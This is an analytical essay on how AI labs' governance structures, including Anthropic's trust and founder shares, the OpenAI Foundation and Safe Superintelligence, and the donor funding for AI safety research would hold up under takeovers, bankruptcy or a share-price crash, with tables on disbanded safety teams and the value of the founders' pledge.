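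The founders' control depends on their staying. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. Even if five founders left at the start of a crisis, outsiders would have to wait about 18 months for the founders' majority to expire. The trust would then matter more. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes as a traditional defence against hostile takeovers.

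Outside shareholders could do little if managers, founders and trustees all agreed to weaken the safeguards. According to Sharma, shareholders can enforce the trust agreement in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. At the offering price, that stake would cost roughly $100 billion, assuming Google's and Amazon's shares and those set aside for charity don't count. A crash would make the stake much cheaper, but a lab in trouble could be sold before new shareholders had held their shares for a year.

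### If a strategic investor wants control

In 2024, Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* asked whether Anthropic's structure could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google. It could probably withstand pressure through shareholder votes. Amazon's and Google's shares are non-voting, and although they would become ordinary voting shares if sold to an unrelated buyer, all the ordinary shares together would still have only 49.9% of the vote.

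Anthropic has already survived the failure of a large investor. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in November 2022. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and Anthropic stayed independent.

Suppliers can still put pressure on a lab without having votes. Cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue, according to International Business Times Australia. If Anthropic couldn't pay its computing bills, Google could offer to wait in return for an earlier model release or exclusive rights to sell the model. Anthropic's directors could refuse, but they would need another way to pay.

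### If Anthropic has to be sold

UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that, according to the prospectus, the structure could hinder an unwanted merger or takeover offer. Delaware law normally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger, so the trust's directors and the founders could probably each stop one. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they would also have some freedom to choose a more careful buyer over one offering more money.

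These defences are much weaker if the founders and directors believe they have no choice. Once a buyer owned the whole company, it could generally replace the directors and rewrite the charter. Safety promises would survive only if the sale contract included them and someone had the right and the money to enforce them.

Bankruptcy is even more dangerous, because creditors rank ahead of shareholders. A court can approve a reorganisation that cancels the old shares, possibly including those held by the trust and the founders. The trustees could ask the court to preserve the company's public purpose, but lenders would not have to pay for it.

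A licence-and-hire deal could bypass Anthropic's governance structure. If Meta hired Anthropic's researchers, they would work under Meta's rules, and the trust would oversee a company without most of its experts. The trust's directors could refuse to license the models, but they couldn't stop people from resigning. So although Anthropic's governance protects it strongly against impatient shareholders, it would offer little protection if the company ran out of money.

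### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has more formal power over its company than Anthropic's trust does. It can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and its safety committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, according to Stokel-Walker.

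The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. That stake is worth about $325 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in late 2026, so the foundation would lose $3.25 billion for each 1% fall in the company's value. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, says of the directors who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees have no such stake in Anthropic.

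OpenAI also agreed to conditions with state attorneys general when it restructured in October 2025, which gives its safeguards an outside enforcer. But OpenAI could ask for new terms, and a commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought it might if its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, so this possibility deserves more attention than it did in June.

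A board's formal power may count for little in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within days, after Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return and most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had led to the firing. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but couldn't keep him out, because the staff could get jobs elsewhere. In a funding freeze, employees might have fewer job offers, but OpenAI would depend even more on its remaining investors.

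Safe Superintelligence relies on a simpler defence. Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI chief scientist, and two colleagues founded it in 2024 with a plan to build safe superintelligence before selling any products. It therefore has no sales targets that could hurry a release, but it also has no sales revenue and depends on investors who are willing to wait. It has published nothing comparable to Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation's agreement with attorneys general. If its money ran low, Sutskever would have to shrink the lab, sell a product sooner or find a parent company.

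### What happened to earlier safety teams

The best-known cases include ethics teams as well as groups studying the dangers of advanced AI:

| Case | What happened | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2014–2021 | Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought the lab but never named its members. It later rejected DeepMind's request for more legal independence. | Strategy and control |
| Twitter, 2022 | Elon Musk bought the company and dismissed nearly all of its machine-learning ethics team. | Money and a new owner's priorities |
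| Microsoft, 2022–2023 | It cut its ethics and society team from about 30 people to seven, then closed it. | Cost cuts and strategy |
| OpenAI, 2024 | It broke up its Superalignment team after both leaders resigned. | Conflict over priorities |
| Meta, 2025 | It cut staff who checked products for privacy and other risks. | Automation |
| OpenAI, 2026 | It closed its small Mission Alignment team and moved the members to other jobs. | Reorganisation, according to OpenAI |

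Twitter is the closest parallel to a takeover under financial stress. Musk's purchase left the company with about $13 billion of debt, and he dismissed roughly half its staff within about a week. The ethics team was among the many teams he cut. However, Twitter wasn't a frontier AI developer, and Musk disagreed with the previous managers about what the company should police.

Microsoft, by contrast, could easily have afforded its team. It closed the team during a round of 10,000 job cuts, soon after announcing a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Managers also wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI but lost the people who helped product designers apply the office's rules.

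OpenAI's Superalignment team is the most relevant case for frontier safety research. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, to use over four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and soon joined Anthropic. He said the team had struggled to get enough compute and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Time. This happened while OpenAI could still raise billions of dollars, and a financial shock would make the same competition for chips fiercer.

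SpaceX's purchase of xAI is harder to interpret. Former xAI employees complained around that time that the company neglected safety, but Musk was in charge before and after the purchase.

Closing a safety team doesn't always reduce safety work, since its members may continue it elsewhere in the company. A team can also keep its name after losing its compute or its influence over releases. The number of people doing safety work, their share of the compute and their power to delay a launch are better measures, but companies rarely publish all three.

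These cases show that a rich company may cut safety work when its leaders want to move faster, but they don't show what a frontier lab would do if it couldn't pay its bills. *What could be more topical on the EAF* similarly claims that fundraising and competition influence Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause fits that claim. Its six-week training delay is evidence against the claim, although the company had plenty of cash by then.

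Sharma suggests that boards test their commitment by working out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17 billion by a fifth. Delaying it for 90 days would cost about $3.4 billion in sales, or less than 2% of the money Anthropic had after its listing. For a lab with the same sales and $5 billion in the bank, the same delay would cost about two-thirds of its cash. That lab's board might be much less willing to delay a launch, even if it had the same legal powers.

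Safety work that helps a lab earn money would be easier to defend from budget cuts. Large business customers won't buy a model that leaks their data, so security testing and checks on harmful answers help a lab sell its models. Research into whether a future model might deceive its developers doesn't help sales in this way, and a lab could cut it heavily while its current products seemed as safe as before.

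### When donors own AI shares

Researchers at universities and independent institutes could continue some of this work, but many rely on donations from people who became rich through technology companies. That funding can fail suddenly, as the collapse of FTX showed. FTX's charitable Future Fund started in February 2022 and by September had committed about $160 million to projects on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of its grants. The bankruptcy managers also tried to recover some money that FTX had already given away.

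Other donors didn't fill the gap at once. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research, paused most new commitments on long-term risks while it reconsidered its plans. Much of its money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and shares in Facebook's parent, Meta, lost nearly two-thirds of their value that year. The same fall in technology assets had affected two funders that seemed separate.

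Anthropic's founders plan to donate 80% of their equity. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* total about 1.7 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.36 billion. Each $1 fall in the share price cuts the pledge's value by about $1.36 billion.

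Most of that money may go to other causes. For illustration, the last column assumes that the founders give 2% of it to AI safety research, spread over ten years:

| Anthropic's share price | Value of the founders' pledge | Safety funding per year |
|---|---|---|
| $97.17 (first day's close) | $132 billion | $265 million |
| $83 (offering price) | $113 billion | $226 million |
| $41.50 (down by half) | $56 billion | $113 million |
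| $8.30 (down by 90%) | $11 billion | $23 million |

Even a 90% fall would leave a large fortune, so the danger is greatest for groups that have already hired staff or signed leases expecting donations. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Inquisitr. A crash before then would reduce the money before charities received it.

Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. That stake was worth about $75 billion at the offering valuation, nearly as much as all the shares sold in the record listing, so the fund couldn't sell it quickly without pushing down the share price.

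FTX's bankruptcy managers could demand some donations back because its executives had misused customers' money. An ordinary fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't give anyone that right, and a charity that had already sold its donated shares would lose nothing. Donors could protect safety research by selling some shares early and paying several years of grants in advance, though they would give up some money if the shares kept rising.

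Diversifying would also make outside researchers more independent, just as having many clients makes it easier for an evaluator to publish bad news.

### How a shock could lead to more safety work

A financially weak lab might do more safety research under a richer parent. Google denied DeepMind the independence it wanted, but it also supplied chips and steady salaries, and DeepMind's technical safety team was growing quickly in 2024. An independent DeepMind might have had more control over its technology but less money for research. Much would depend on the buyer, since a lab could gain colleagues and compute from a company with an established safety group but could lose its safety team within months under a company in a hurry.

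A takeover can also increase a lab's legal duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report on how they assess catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. A lab with no revenue, but whose models used enough compute to fall under the law, could therefore avoid those duties while independent and become subject to them as soon as Google or Meta bought it. The extra duties in the EU's AI Act similarly include assessing and reducing serious risks.

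Such rules would protect testing and reporting better than open-ended research. A company has to produce its risk assessment whatever its finances, but it can usually comply without paying 20 people to study a problem that may appear in five years.

Researchers who lose their jobs might also start or join independent groups. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, so experience gained outside a lab can later help people oversee a lab.

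A crash would make chips cheaper for safety groups outside the labs, but it would also shrink the donations that pay their staff. They would still need labs for access to closed models. Governments could cover some of the shortfall. Britain's AI Security Institute already employs researchers and funds outside work on alignment, and its budget doesn't depend directly on AI share prices. If governments and donors set money aside before a crash, they could hire experienced safety researchers as the labs let them go.
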